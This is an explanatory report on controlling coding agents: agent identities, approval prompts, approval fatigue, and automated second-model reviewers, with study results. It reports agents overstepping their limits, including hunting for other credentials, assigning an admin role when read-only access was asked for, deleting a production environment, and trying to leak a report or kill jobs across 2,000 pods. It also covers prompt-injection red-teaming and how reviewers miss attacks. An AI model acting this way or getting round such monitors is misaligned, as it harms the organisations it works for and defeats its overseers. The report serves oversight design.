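Claude Tag, the agent Anthropic's staff use in Slack, has its own accounts. It posts as the Claude app, opens pull requests as the Claude GitHub App and queries data through a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person. Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* (2026) gives two reasons for this. Agents now respond to events long after the person who made the request has logged off. And when three engineers and a product manager are debugging in one channel, no single person's access is always the right one.

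Administrators set the agent's basic access for the whole Slack workspace and can change it for individual channels. For example, they might give the agent read-only access to the data warehouse in a general channel and write access in the data team's private channel. Each private channel has a separate identity, so a mistake in the legal team's channel can't affect code the agent wasn't given access to there. Revoking an identity ends the agent's access everywhere that identity was used.

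The agent's access no longer depends on who is asking. A channel member who can't open a code repository can ask Claude to read it, if the channel's settings allow that. Anthropic acknowledges that this is unusual but considers it necessary for agents that work with whole teams. The arrangement closely resembles Hardy's compiler, which used its own license on behalf of a customer who had no such right. Administrators can reduce the risk by limiting the agent's access in each channel to what the least-privileged member may see, or, on enterprise plans, by choosing who can use the agent.

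Anthropic plans to add a check so that Claude acts only if both the channel's settings and the requester's own permissions allow it. That would close the gap for the repository. A similar check would have protected Tymshare's billing file, but applying it to every write would also have stopped the compiler from recording its statistics, because customers had no right to write to the statistics file either. A scheduled task with no current requester raises a similar difficulty, so companies will probably need exceptions.

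According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Tag, connected services record its actions under the agent's service account, and its pull requests link back to the Slack thread they came from. A security team can therefore easily separate the agent's work from employees' work. To find out who requested a database query, the team may have to match the database's log against Claude Tag's own records. Saltzer and Schroeder called the principal the "unit of accountability", but a service account can't be held responsible for a mistake, so the company still has to decide who is.

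Someone also has to review each channel's access as people join, since new members can use all of it through the agent. Anthropic, which sells the product, gives mixed advice on how much access to grant. It reports that the teams that benefit most give Claude generous access from the start and reduce it later, but it also recommends starting in a few channels and extending access one grant at a time. Its deployment guide recommends minimal permissions for an agent's service account. The cautious advice is better for systems where a mistake would be hard to reverse.

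#### Choosing between them

Anthropic expects that agents may eventually combine their own identities with access inherited from users. Claude Tag already does this to some extent, since it handles direct messages under the user's own account. For an engineer's own coding session, a token that covers part of the engineer's access seems the best fit, because the engineer is clearly accountable for the work. The case for a separate identity is stronger when an agent serves a whole channel or starts work by itself.

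There is no settled standard yet for agent identity and authorization. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) is a draft proposal for a US National Institute of Standards and Technology project on the subject. The project would adapt existing identity and access management systems for use with agents, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the draft received over 600 formal responses.

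### When the agent looks for more access

After an authentication error, one agent began searching for other credentials. Anthropic's reviewer is designed to block such searches because a token found that way may be meant for a different task. An agent that inherits an engineer's access on a laptop could well find another token, and it would then act with that token's rights.

A session token or a separate identity helps only if the agent can't reach other credentials. An agent with a limited account can still pick up the engineer's token from a readable file, and the server will then log the agent's actions under the engineer's name. Narrower access also means the agent is refused more often, which gives it more occasions to look for other credentials. Platform teams that tighten access should therefore give agents an approved way to ask for more. Anthropic plans to let Claude Tag users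 approve a single sensitive action without permanently widening the agent's access.

An agent can also give someone else too much access. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a request to set up read-only billing access. Claude tried to assign a cloud role, a named bundle of permissions, that gave full administrative control of the account. The automated reviewer detected the mismatch and blocked the action.

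A short-lived token would not have been enough here, because the role it assigned could have stayed in place for months after the token expired at the end of the session. Giving the agent its own identity would have made the assignment easier to trace but would not have prevented it. It is more useful to limit which roles the agent can assign. An agent that sets up billing access could have permission to assign only the billing-viewer role, so the cloud service would refuse a request to assign anything broader.

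### The AWS interruption

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, was involved in an interruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business. According to GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools*, four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper about a 13-hour interruption in mid-December 2025. Engineers had let Kiro make changes, and it decided that the best course was to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior AWS employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

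Amazon attributed the interruption to user error, a misconfigured role, and said any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. The interruption affected one service, used by customers to track cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. According to the Financial Times article *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, Amazon said Kiro asks for authorization by default, but the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". The Decoder reported that Amazon also said it had no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools.

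Employees also told the Financial Times that an AI tool had been involved in a second, earlier disruption. Amazon called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

Both accounts of the December interruption could be true. Kiro could have chosen to delete the environment, and the engineer's role could have wrongly allowed it. Amazon's explanation does not rule out a flaw in the platform's design, because an agent that inherits an engineer's access also inherits any error in how the company set up that access. An engineer might never use an excessive permission, or even know about it, but an agent looking for a way to finish its task might try it. Agents could therefore plausibly make such errors more dangerous, though one disputed incident is not enough to establish that they do. Amazon sells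 Kiro, so it has an interest in blaming the settings, and the newspaper's sources were anonymous.

Amazon responded by adding safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to production systems. This follows another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, separation of privilege, which holds that a lock needing two keys is safer because no single accident or breach of trust can open it. Peer review provides that protection only if the reviewer examines the request independently instead of trusting that the engineer or agent has already checked it.

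## Approval prompts and what human review adds

An approval prompt applies the two-key principle to a single action, which runs only if a person allows it. That person knows what they wanted the agent to do, so an engineer who said "clean up old branches", meaning only local ones, can refuse a command that would delete branches from the shared server.

Approval prompts depend on a person who reads each request, can judge whether the action is dangerous, is willing to refuse it, and sees few enough requests to stay attentive. If people read 80% of dangerous requests, recognize the danger in 80% of those, and refuse 80% of the ones they recognize, they stop only about half of the dangerous requests (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51%). Too many requests could lower all three percentages.

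### What approval rates can show

In Anthropic's earlier data, Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts. In August 2026, Anthropic put the figure at 97%. Both figures cover users in general, so they don't show how Anthropic's own engineers behave. Anthropic takes the high approval rates as a sign of approval fatigue, where people stop paying close attention to what they approve, and says it appeared within weeks.

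A high approval rate doesn't prove inattention, though, because most requests are harmless and an attentive person would approve nearly all of them. The overall rate combines two quite different rates:

overall approval rate = (share harmless × approval rate for harmless requests) + (share dangerous × approval rate for dangerous requests)

If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a reviewer who refuses only the dangerous ones would approve 99.9% of requests, close to the 100% approved by someone who never looks. On that assumption, a 97% approval rate is lower than safety alone would require, so most refusals probably concern something else, such as an approach the user dislikes. The rise from 93% may reflect less careful users, agents proposing fewer objectionable actions, or both.

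Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval before starting work, against 3% of requests for single actions, so they are clearly willing to refuse the agent. Neither rate measures how often users stop a dangerous action, and the gap between them doesn't directly measure attention. A plan contains many choices, and a user can reject it as a matter of taste, whereas a request to run the tests gives them little to object to.

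### Reading the request

Surveys suggest that many developers do not read every permission request carefully. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which the researchers think is probably an underestimate.

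About 77% of respondents check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully, and 64% do so when a request is unexpected. This is a sensible way to use limited time, but reviewers can miss a dangerous request that looks routine.

A platform team can't assume that developers who review an agent's code carefully also review its actions carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and asked how often they approved seven types of action without close review. Of these developers, 64% often did so for at least one type. The share for individual types ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close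 review, compared with 67% of the rest, and the difference was not statistically significant.

Developers who knew about the risks didn't review actions more closely either. Of those who were aware of a security or privacy incident or a concerning practice, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported no such awareness. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This may be because people who approve freely see more things go wrong. Whatever the reason, telling engineers about past incidents is unlikely to be enough to make them review actions closely.

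Both surveys relied on volunteers describing their own habits, and neither sample represents engineers at AI companies.

### Judging the action

Even a developer who can read a shell command may not know what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a setup script, which looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code the script contains. The developer would have to read the script to judge the request. The paper links user review to 105 of the 290 problem reports it analyzes, including 31 in which the approval prompt was uninformative and 80 in which the user had let actions through automatically.

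Reviewers sometimes need information that isn't in the code. When an agent picked a cluster job because its name was similar, a prompt showing the command and the job's name might have looked fine to the engineer. The engineer would also have needed to know who owned the job, which the harness could have looked up and displayed.

According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in current products consist of a raw command on a single line, the least informative format the paper identifies. The most informative formats are abstract plans and previews of the exact changes to a file, but products use those for approving plans and file edits, not shell commands, which can do the most damage.

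Developers may also overestimate how well they follow an agent's work. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 73% believed they fully understood their agents' behavior, yet 63% had doubts about actions the agents claimed to be taking. One interviewee described approving an action and then watching the agent do something other than what they expected. Anthropic expects such errors to become harder to notice as agents write more ambitious commands and people supervise several agents at once.

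### Willingness to refuse

People do refuse requests that are clear and have unwelcome consequences. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. The agent proposed 18 actions, each described in plain language, and seven of them went beyond the assigned task. The 34 participants who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions and allowed 94.1% of the actions the task required.

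Their refusals depended heavily on what the agent proposed. Only 21% approved a public post announcing that the user was traveling, but 88% approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, though the task included neither. The call looked helpful, as do many overeager actions by coding agents, so the 59.6% figure is less reassuring than it first appears.

Another 35 participants chose in advance whether to set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. When these rules later led to requests that went beyond the task, participants approved 67% of them, compared with 40% among the people who decided on everything. Yan treats this comparison cautiously, because the requests each person saw depended on the rules they had written. Still, choosing "ask" clearly doesn't mean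 someone is ready to refuse. If an action should never happen, a platform team should block it instead of setting it to "ask".

Refusing a request also stops the engineer's work mid-task, and someone has to find another way to do it. A refusal can be ambiguous, since the agent may take it to rule out only that command and try another with the same effect. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems let users specify whether they are rejecting one action or the whole approach.

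### Repetition

Habituation, a weakening response to a repeated stimulus, sets in quickly with security warnings. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues used brain scans and found that activity in visual processing centers dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning.

Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), tested whether this affects what people do. For three weeks, 102 students chose and installed phone apps from a store the researchers had secretly built. The researchers told them never to install an app that requested any of four permissions, such as charging purchases to the user's credit card, and made them pass a quiz on the list before starting. The students saw an average of about five permission warnings per weekday. Over the three weeks, the share of risky apps they rejected fell from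 87% to 64%.

Changing the warning's appearance slowed the decline. Rejections fell to 55% among students who always saw the same design and to 76% among those whose warnings kept changing. A day without warnings also partly restored the response. However, nothing bad happened to students who ignored a warning, and Vance and colleagues acknowledge that some may have concluded the danger wasn't real.

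Users of coding agents are in a similar position, because nearly everything they approve turns out fine. They also face many more requests. Anthropic describes developers handling dozens or hundreds a day. Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, report the same problem at Cursor, another company that makes coding agents, where people stop reading carefully after enough repeated prompts. A new color or animation might help with an occasional warning, but it probably wouldn't be enough for hundreds of requests.

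People do heed some warnings. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) analyzed 25.4 million browser warnings shown to Chrome and Firefox users during ordinary browsing. Firefox users clicked through 7.2% of warnings about malicious software, while Chrome users clicked through 70.2% of warnings that the browser couldn't verify a website's identity.

One likely reason is that malware warnings are almost always right, whereas a misconfigured but harmless website can trigger an identity warning, so clicking through an identity warning can be reasonable. Users also showed signs of fatigue. They clicked through the most common identity error 82% of the time, compared with 57% for expired certificates, and did so faster.

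Technically skilled users were not necessarily more cautious. Linux users, whom Akhawe and Felt treat as more technically skilled on average, clicked through 34.8% of Firefox's warnings about fraudulent websites, compared with 8.9% of Windows users. Requiring extra clicks didn't seem to deter people much. The lesson for a platform team is to make sure that prompts usually signal a real risk. Adding another confirmation button to a harmless request only gives engineers more practice at clicking through.

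### The study of 1,053 testers

The most direct evidence on dangerous commands comes from a study that Anthropic published in August 2026, when it announced that its automated reviewer would become the default for many Claude Code users. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behavior the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

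The testers refused the command in 143 sessions, or 13.6%. The automated reviewer judged the same commands and blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused six that the reviewer allowed. The remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
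| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If commands had needed approval from both the testers and the reviewer, the two checks would have stopped 943 dangerous commands (137 + 800 + 6), six more than the reviewer's 937. This would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. The false negative rate, the share of dangerous actions that a check lets through, was 86.4% for the testers and 11.0% for the reviewer.

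A second check is most valuable when it catches what the first one misses. Here the testers caught 15% of the commands that the reviewer blocked but only 5% (6 of 116) of those it allowed. The difference is uncertain because six is a small number, but it suggests that the commands the reviewer missed were also harder for people to recognize.

The share of dangerous commands that testers refused fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat. This fits the research on habituation, although the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. Fewer prompts would help, but testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands even early in a session, so repetition within the session can't account for most of the misses.

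The study has serious limits. Anthropic paid for it and sells the product that came out ahead, although the vendor recorded the results. The testers worked in a practice project and had no stake in the code. An engineer would presumably take more care with a command that would delete their own team's database. Akhawe and Felt discuss an earlier laboratory study by Sotirakopoulos and colleagues in which more than 40% of participants said the setting had influenced them to click through browser warnings, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task.

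The study's task was also easier than real work in other ways. The testers knew they were being evaluated, and the commands were clearly dangerous, whereas an overeager action often looks like a reasonable next step. The published results don't include how many harmless commands the reviewer would have blocked in the same sessions, so they don't show which check is better overall.

The 13.6% figure therefore probably doesn't apply exactly to engineers at an AI company. But those engineers would have to catch more than six times that share of dangerous commands to match the reviewer. That seems possible for an expert examining one important change, but unlikely for someone who has already approved dozens of commands that afternoon.

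### What people review well

People are better at reviewing plans. A plan describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do before it starts, and the engineer is unusually well placed to judge whether that is what they wanted. Developers say they intervene mostly because the agent isn't doing what they wanted. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 51% because it had changed more than they requested. Only 34% intervened because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

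Approving a plan doesn't force the agent to follow it, so the sandbox and the agent's credentials still have to limit each step. The platform can also have the agent pause and check with the user when it departs from the plan or finds the instructions ambiguous. Most of the developers (57%) wanted it to pause for ambiguous instructions.

Finished changes are also well suited to review, because the engineer can see exactly what the agent altered, run the tests and take as long as necessary before merging. In the survey, developers who inspected code changes line by line were also less likely to approve several sensitive types of action, including destructive commands, without close review. The survey can't show whether inspecting the changes made them more cautious.

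The main obstacle to review is the size of the changes. In the same survey, 55% found changes that were large or spanned many files difficult to review, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with the code agents produce. A platform team can make review easier by having agents submit smaller changes. Reviewing the finished code still won't reveal an action that left no trace in it, such as uploading an engineer's access token to a shared cluster.

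Many experienced users supervise an agent by watching it work. According to Anthropic, they approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users but also interrupt the agent more often. The Decoder, reporting on the company's research, put full automatic approval at about 20% of sessions for new users and noted that experienced users don't intervene much more often than others. Interrupting works well when an agent is slowly going in the wrong direction, but it helps little when a deletion takes only a second or the engineer is away.

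It still makes sense for a person to decide on rare steps with serious consequences. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, even though its reviewer did much better in the study. The testers' results don't contradict this advice, because the testers were not experts making an occasional decision about a system they knew. There is less direct evidence for this kind of review than against routine prompts, but it comes much closer than they do to satisfying the four premises. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers wanted the agent to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code.

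The platform has to give the person approving an action enough information to decide. Before an agent deletes branches from a shared server, for example, the approval prompt could list the branches, their owners and any work that exists nowhere else, and state whether the deletion can be undone. An engineer who meant to delete only the copies on their own machine would then have a good chance of noticing the mistake.

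## Automated review of agent actions by a second model

Most actions a coding agent proposes don't need a person's full attention, so an automated reviewer can decide on them instead. Its main disadvantage is that it has to infer the engineer's intent from what they typed.

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, explain why OpenAI has a second agent review the main agent's actions instead of having the main agent check its own. Developers optimize the main agent to finish the user's task, which pushes it to treat an approval boundary as another obstacle. The reviewer has only one decision to make, and its developers can test and improve it separately.

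### One command through auto mode

Suppose an engineer using Claude Code's auto mode types "clean up old branches", and the agent proposes a shell command that would delete a dozen branches from the shared server. The harness first checks for a matching permission rule, which can allow the command, forbid it or send it to a person for approval. If the engineer has allowed all Python commands to avoid prompts, auto mode ignores that rule, because a Python script can do almost anything and the rule would let it run without review by the second model. Narrow rules, such as permission to run the project's tests, still apply.

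No rule matches the deletion. The harness then checks whether the action only reads data or edits files in the project folder, since most such actions run without review. The deletion does neither, so the harness sends it to the reviewer, which Anthropic calls a classifier.

Anthropic's reviewer works in two stages. The first is a fast filter that answers only yes or no and is told to block when in doubt. If the filter finds nothing wrong, the command runs. If it flags the command, the model reviews the same material again, reasoning step by step before it decides. Most actions pass the filter, which limits the cost of the slower stage.

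Under its instructions, the reviewer should judge what a command would really do. If the agent runs a script it wrote earlier, the reviewer should judge the script's contents. It compares the action with a list of things to block, then with a list of exceptions, and then with what the user authorized. Anything the agent chose by itself counts as unauthorized until the user agrees to it. Anthropic expects the reviewer to block the deletion because it is destructive and the engineer never mentioned the server.

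The agent receives the reason for the refusal and an instruction to look for a safer approach without working around the block. It might delete only the local copies, or ask the engineer. If the engineer wants the server's branches deleted too, a general "you can delete branches" won't be enough. According to Anthropic's documentation from November 2026, an approval must name both the action and the specific thing that makes it dangerous, and it normally covers one action. No approval is enough for some actions. To send secrets to an outside destination, for example, the engineer has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

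After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the engineer. This stops an agent from trying one variation after another until one is allowed. Unattended sessions have nobody to ask, so Claude Code at first ended them when they reached a limit. It now refuses the action and lets the agent continue, which makes long jobs more likely to finish but also gives a persistent agent more attempts.

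An engineer can tighten the rules in conversation by writing, for example, "don't push", and the reviewer should then block pushes it would otherwise allow. This limit exists only in the conversation, which the reviewer rereads at each check, so it is lost if the harness shortens a long conversation and drops that message. A rule that forbids the command is more dependable. Anthropic also revises the built-in rules. Auto mode originally blocked pushes straight to the main branch, but the current defaults allow them and rely on the server's branch protection to reject them. A platform team that relied on the earlier default would need to add its own rule.

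When one agent delegates work to another, the task appears where a user's message would normally be, so everything in it looks authorized to a reviewer that checks for the user's consent. Auto mode therefore reviews the task before the second agent starts. It also reviews the finished work, in case something the second agent read redirected it, but if it finds a problem at that stage, it only attaches a warning to the results.

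### The same command through Auto-review

Codex's sandbox has no network access by default, so the command to delete branches from the server can't run there. The agent has to ask for approval to run it outside the sandbox. In manual mode, the engineer gets the prompt. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation explains that with Auto-review on, a second Codex agent decides instead, while the sandbox's limits stay the same.

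The reviewer gets the agent's exact request and a shortened transcript with the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls and their results. It doesn't get the agent's hidden reasoning. It can run read-only checks, though it rarely does. Here it could read the list of branches that the agent retrieved, and might look up who last changed them. It considers both the likely damage and what the user asked for, so it can approve a risky action that the user explicitly requested.

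If the reviewer refuses an action, Codex tells the agent not to pursue the same outcome by another route. The agent may continue only with a materially safer alternative, and otherwise must stop and ask. Codex ends the turn after three refusals in a row, or ten among the turn's last fifty reviews. An engineer who disagrees with a refusal can approve one retry of that exact action. The reviewer checks the retry too, and can refuse it again if the company's policy doesn't let users override that kind of refusal.

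Both products also block an action when the reviewer fails to return a usable verdict. *Harness Engineering* describes this behavior in Codex's source code for timeouts and malformed verdicts, and Claude Code does the same when it receives no verdict. A fault in the reviewer therefore interrupts work instead of letting unchecked actions through.

| | Auto mode | Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Actions it reviews | Those that permission rules and the exemptions for reading and project edits don't settle | Requests to cross the sandbox boundary, and some calls to connected tools |
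| What the reviewer reads | User messages, standing project instructions and most tool calls | User messages, the agent's visible messages, relevant tool calls and their results |
| Limit on refusals | 3 in a row or 20 in a session, then it asks the user | 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50, then it ends the turn |

The first row matters most for actions inside the project. If an agent runs a shell command to delete files that version control has never saved, auto mode's reviewer should examine the command and, by default, block it if it would irreversibly destroy files that existed before the session. Auto-review does not review that command because the sandbox already permits it. OpenAI advises companies to keep the number of reviews low. If many mundane actions still reach the reviewer, OpenAI recommends adjusting the boundary, for instance by making one scratch folder writable, before changing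 the reviewer's policy to approve them.

### What the reviewer should read

Anthropic hides the agent's prose from the reviewer so that the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. The agent might claim that the user had already approved a step or that a branch belonged to the agent, and the reviewer could accept the claim. Anthropic also hides tool results, because planted instructions usually arrive in them. A separate check scans those results before the agent reads them and attaches a warning to anything that looks like an attempt to redirect the agent.

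Anthropic also tested showing the reviewer more or less of the transcript. When the reviewer also read the agent's messages and the tool results, it caught fewer overeager actions, perhaps because the longer transcript was harder to read and contained more of the agent's own framing. When the reviewer read only tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had clearly asked for.

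The chosen design leaves the reviewer without some of the facts it needs. If an agent cancels job "abc123" and the user never mentioned that ID, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked it up or invented it. Anthropic accepted this limitation at first but has since supplied some of the missing information. Before running a command that would discard unsaved work, Claude Code itself now checks the project's state and gives the reviewer the result. It also checks whether the destination of a push is public or private. A platform team can supply other facts through its own scripts, such as who owns a cluster job.

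Both products decide whether to allow a command before seeing its effects. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) tests approval that considers a command's consequences, in a harness that rolls back any command the reviewer blocks. This could help with scripts whose effects are hard to predict from their text. It works best for changes to local files, since a harness can't recall data already sent to an outside server.

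### Anthropic's first error rates

Anthropic reported tests on three sets of actions when it introduced auto mode. The first set was 10,000 real tool calls from its employees' sessions, which it used to measure how often the reviewer would interrupt harmless work. The fast filter alone had a false positive rate of 8.5%, or about 850 wrongly blocked calls. Adding the reasoning stage cut the rate to 0.4%, or about 40 calls.

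The reasoning stage only examines actions the filter has flagged. It can release those actions but can't catch any the filter let through, so it can only add misses. It raised the false negative rate from 6.6% to 17% (about 9 misses) on 52 real overeager actions, and from 1.8% to 5.7% on 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out. Anthropic accepted more misses to make the reviewer practical for all-day use.

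The reviewer missed 9 of 52 overeager actions, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30% for the true miss rate. That range assumes the 52 cases are representative, but they came only from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterward. The set excludes overeager actions that nobody noticed, and the reviewer may well overlook those too.

The practical effect of these rates depends on how often agents attempt something dangerous. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 actions are dangerous, and Anthropic's two rates hold:

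| | Dangerous | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer blocks | 8 | 40 |
| Reviewer allows | 2 | 9,950 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 |

Of the 10 dangerous actions, about 2 (17%) get through, or anywhere from 1 to 3 given the uncertainty. Only 8 of the reviewer's 48 blocks are correct, even though it wrongly blocks just one harmless action in 250. If better training reduced dangerous actions to 1 in 10,000, the reviewer would still block about 40 harmless actions, and only about one block in 50 would be correct. Engineers could then reasonably see the reviewer as a nuisance, although it would be as accurate as before.

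Repeated false refusals can become a security problem. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) warns that frustrated users may turn a check off or grant broader permissions. Auto mode reduces the frustration by letting the agent continue after a refusal. The agent usually needs only one retry after a wrong block, and the engineer may never need to deal with it. This is a considerable advantage over a system that stops and waits for the engineer 40 times.

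At the same rates that produced the 2 missed actions, a company whose agents take a million actions a day would let about 170 dangerous ones through each day. Most might do little damage, but the company would still need limits on files, networks and credentials that apply even to actions the reviewer approves.

### OpenAI's snapshot

Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions that Codex took inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and needed no review. Auto-review considered the other 720, approved 713 and refused 7. The agent found a safer way to continue after 4 of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other 3. In manual mode, all 720 would have interrupted someone. OpenAI reports roughly 200 times fewer stops overall.

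The snapshot measures interruptions, so it doesn't show how many of the 713 approved actions were dangerous or whether the 7 refusals were right. In a separate usability test, OpenAI found that Auto-review approved 99.1% of the requests to leave the sandbox that its own users had approved. Since people approve almost everything, Auto-review may have been right to refuse some of the remaining 0.9%.

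OpenAI measured safety on synthetic cases because its real traffic contained too few dangerous actions. Auto-review refused 90.3% of overeager actions, which included unintended data transfers, weakened security settings and irreversible operations. It refused 99.3% of prompt injection cases that involved running outside code, stealing secrets or uploading data. That refusal rate fell to 90.2% when OpenAI included destructive deletions and data tampering. Trębacz and colleagues explain that Auto-review mostly allowed the additional cases because it judged them not serious enough to refuse, and that researchers often agreed.

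The 90.3% that OpenAI's reviewer caught is not directly comparable with the 83% that Anthropic's caught. Anthropic used 52 actions that agents had really attempted, while OpenAI constructed its cases, and an invented example of overreach may be more obvious than a real one. The rates at which the two reviewers refused harmless actions are also hard to compare. Anthropic's 0.4% is a share of ordinary tool calls, most of which are easy to allow, whereas OpenAI's 0.9% is a share of the requests that its sandbox had already singled out. Because that group is smaller, OpenAI's reviewer could still interrupt people less often overall, and in the snapshot it refused 7 actions in 10,000.

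Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test its auto mode and OpenAI's Auto-review, using versions from July 2026. Anthropic reports that 72 prompt injection scenarios, each run 10 times, never succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but succeeded in 5.83% of runs against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Without a reviewer, the success rates were 0.09% against the Claude models and 19.03% against GPT-5.6 Sol. The difference between the products therefore comes largely from the models. Auto-review cut the success rate by about two-thirds, but the Claude models' rate was already so low that the test could show very little about what auto mode adds. The test also used a browser connection that lacked either company's own browser safeguards, and OpenAI updated Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

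### Evidence since the launch

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode in a two-week pilot by inserting synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had succeeded and withheld another set. Anthropic then improved the reviewer, mainly by giving it more information about the project and clearer rules on where data may go. Across both sets, the share of attacks the reviewer missed fell from 12% to 7%.

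The attacks that Apollo withheld are the better test, because Anthropic couldn't adjust the reviewer to fit them. The new version caught about half of the withheld attacks that the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those that the old one had caught. So the improvement seems to extend beyond the examples Anthropic studied. Because changes can also introduce new misses, a platform team that changes its reviewer's instructions should rerun the cases the reviewer used to handle correctly. The 7% miss rate applies to attacks that people built to defeat the reviewer and isn't an estimate of misses in ordinary use.

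Apollo's own account, *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026), discusses when a reviewer should intervene, which error rates don't measure. An agent might add a harmful line to a script that does nothing until someone runs it. A reviewer that blocks the edit will also block many harmless drafts, but one that waits until the script runs has fewer chances to intervene. For some of these changes, Anthropic's current rules place the check between the edit and the run. Agents can edit most project files freely, but the reviewer checks a commit or push for changes that would send secrets out once they run.

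Anthropic has also compared real sessions that used manual approval with ones that used auto mode. From May to June 2026, it took sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleted rows in a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the manual approval sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

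This is some of the more relevant evidence because it concerns real work, but it can't show that auto mode caused the difference. Users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flag more harmless sessions in auto mode, the share of flagged sessions with serious harm will be lower there even if the true risk is the same. The result is still consistent with the study of paid testers.

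Auto mode is the default for all internal use of Claude Code at Anthropic. The blogger Simon Willison reports that two employees told him "almost every single person uses auto mode" there. OpenAI's engineers have adopted Auto-review too. By late April 2026, it accounted for a majority of the text that Codex's desktop app processed inside the company.

Two actions that auto mode blocked inside Anthropic show the kind of harm a reviewer can prevent. In one session, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. In another, a long-running agent tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods (groups of containers running on a cluster) and had queued deletions that would have shut down training jobs occupying hundreds of GPUs. The reviewer flagged this second action before it ran.

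These cases are a good argument for having a reviewer, although a list of successes doesn't show how many similar actions the reviewer missed. They also show how much access the agents had. A network allowlist that excluded the code-sharing site would have prevented the leak, and a credential limited to the agent's own jobs might have prevented the mass shutdown, both without relying on a model's judgment.

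### Misread consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer detected the dangerous action, such as a deletion or a change to infrastructure, but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. One user said "clean up the PR" (pull request), and the reviewer took this as consent to overwrite the branch's history on the server. In other cases, it applied an earlier approval to a later, similar action. Anthropic tried rewriting the reviewer's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

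The most detailed independent test suggests that the reviewer often lacks the information to do better. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave three agents (Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code) 128 operations tasks, such as canceling jobs and deleting branches. Many requests did not state the task's limits. In one, the user asked the agent to remove old experiment files without saying whose, though the answer key permitted removing only the user's own.

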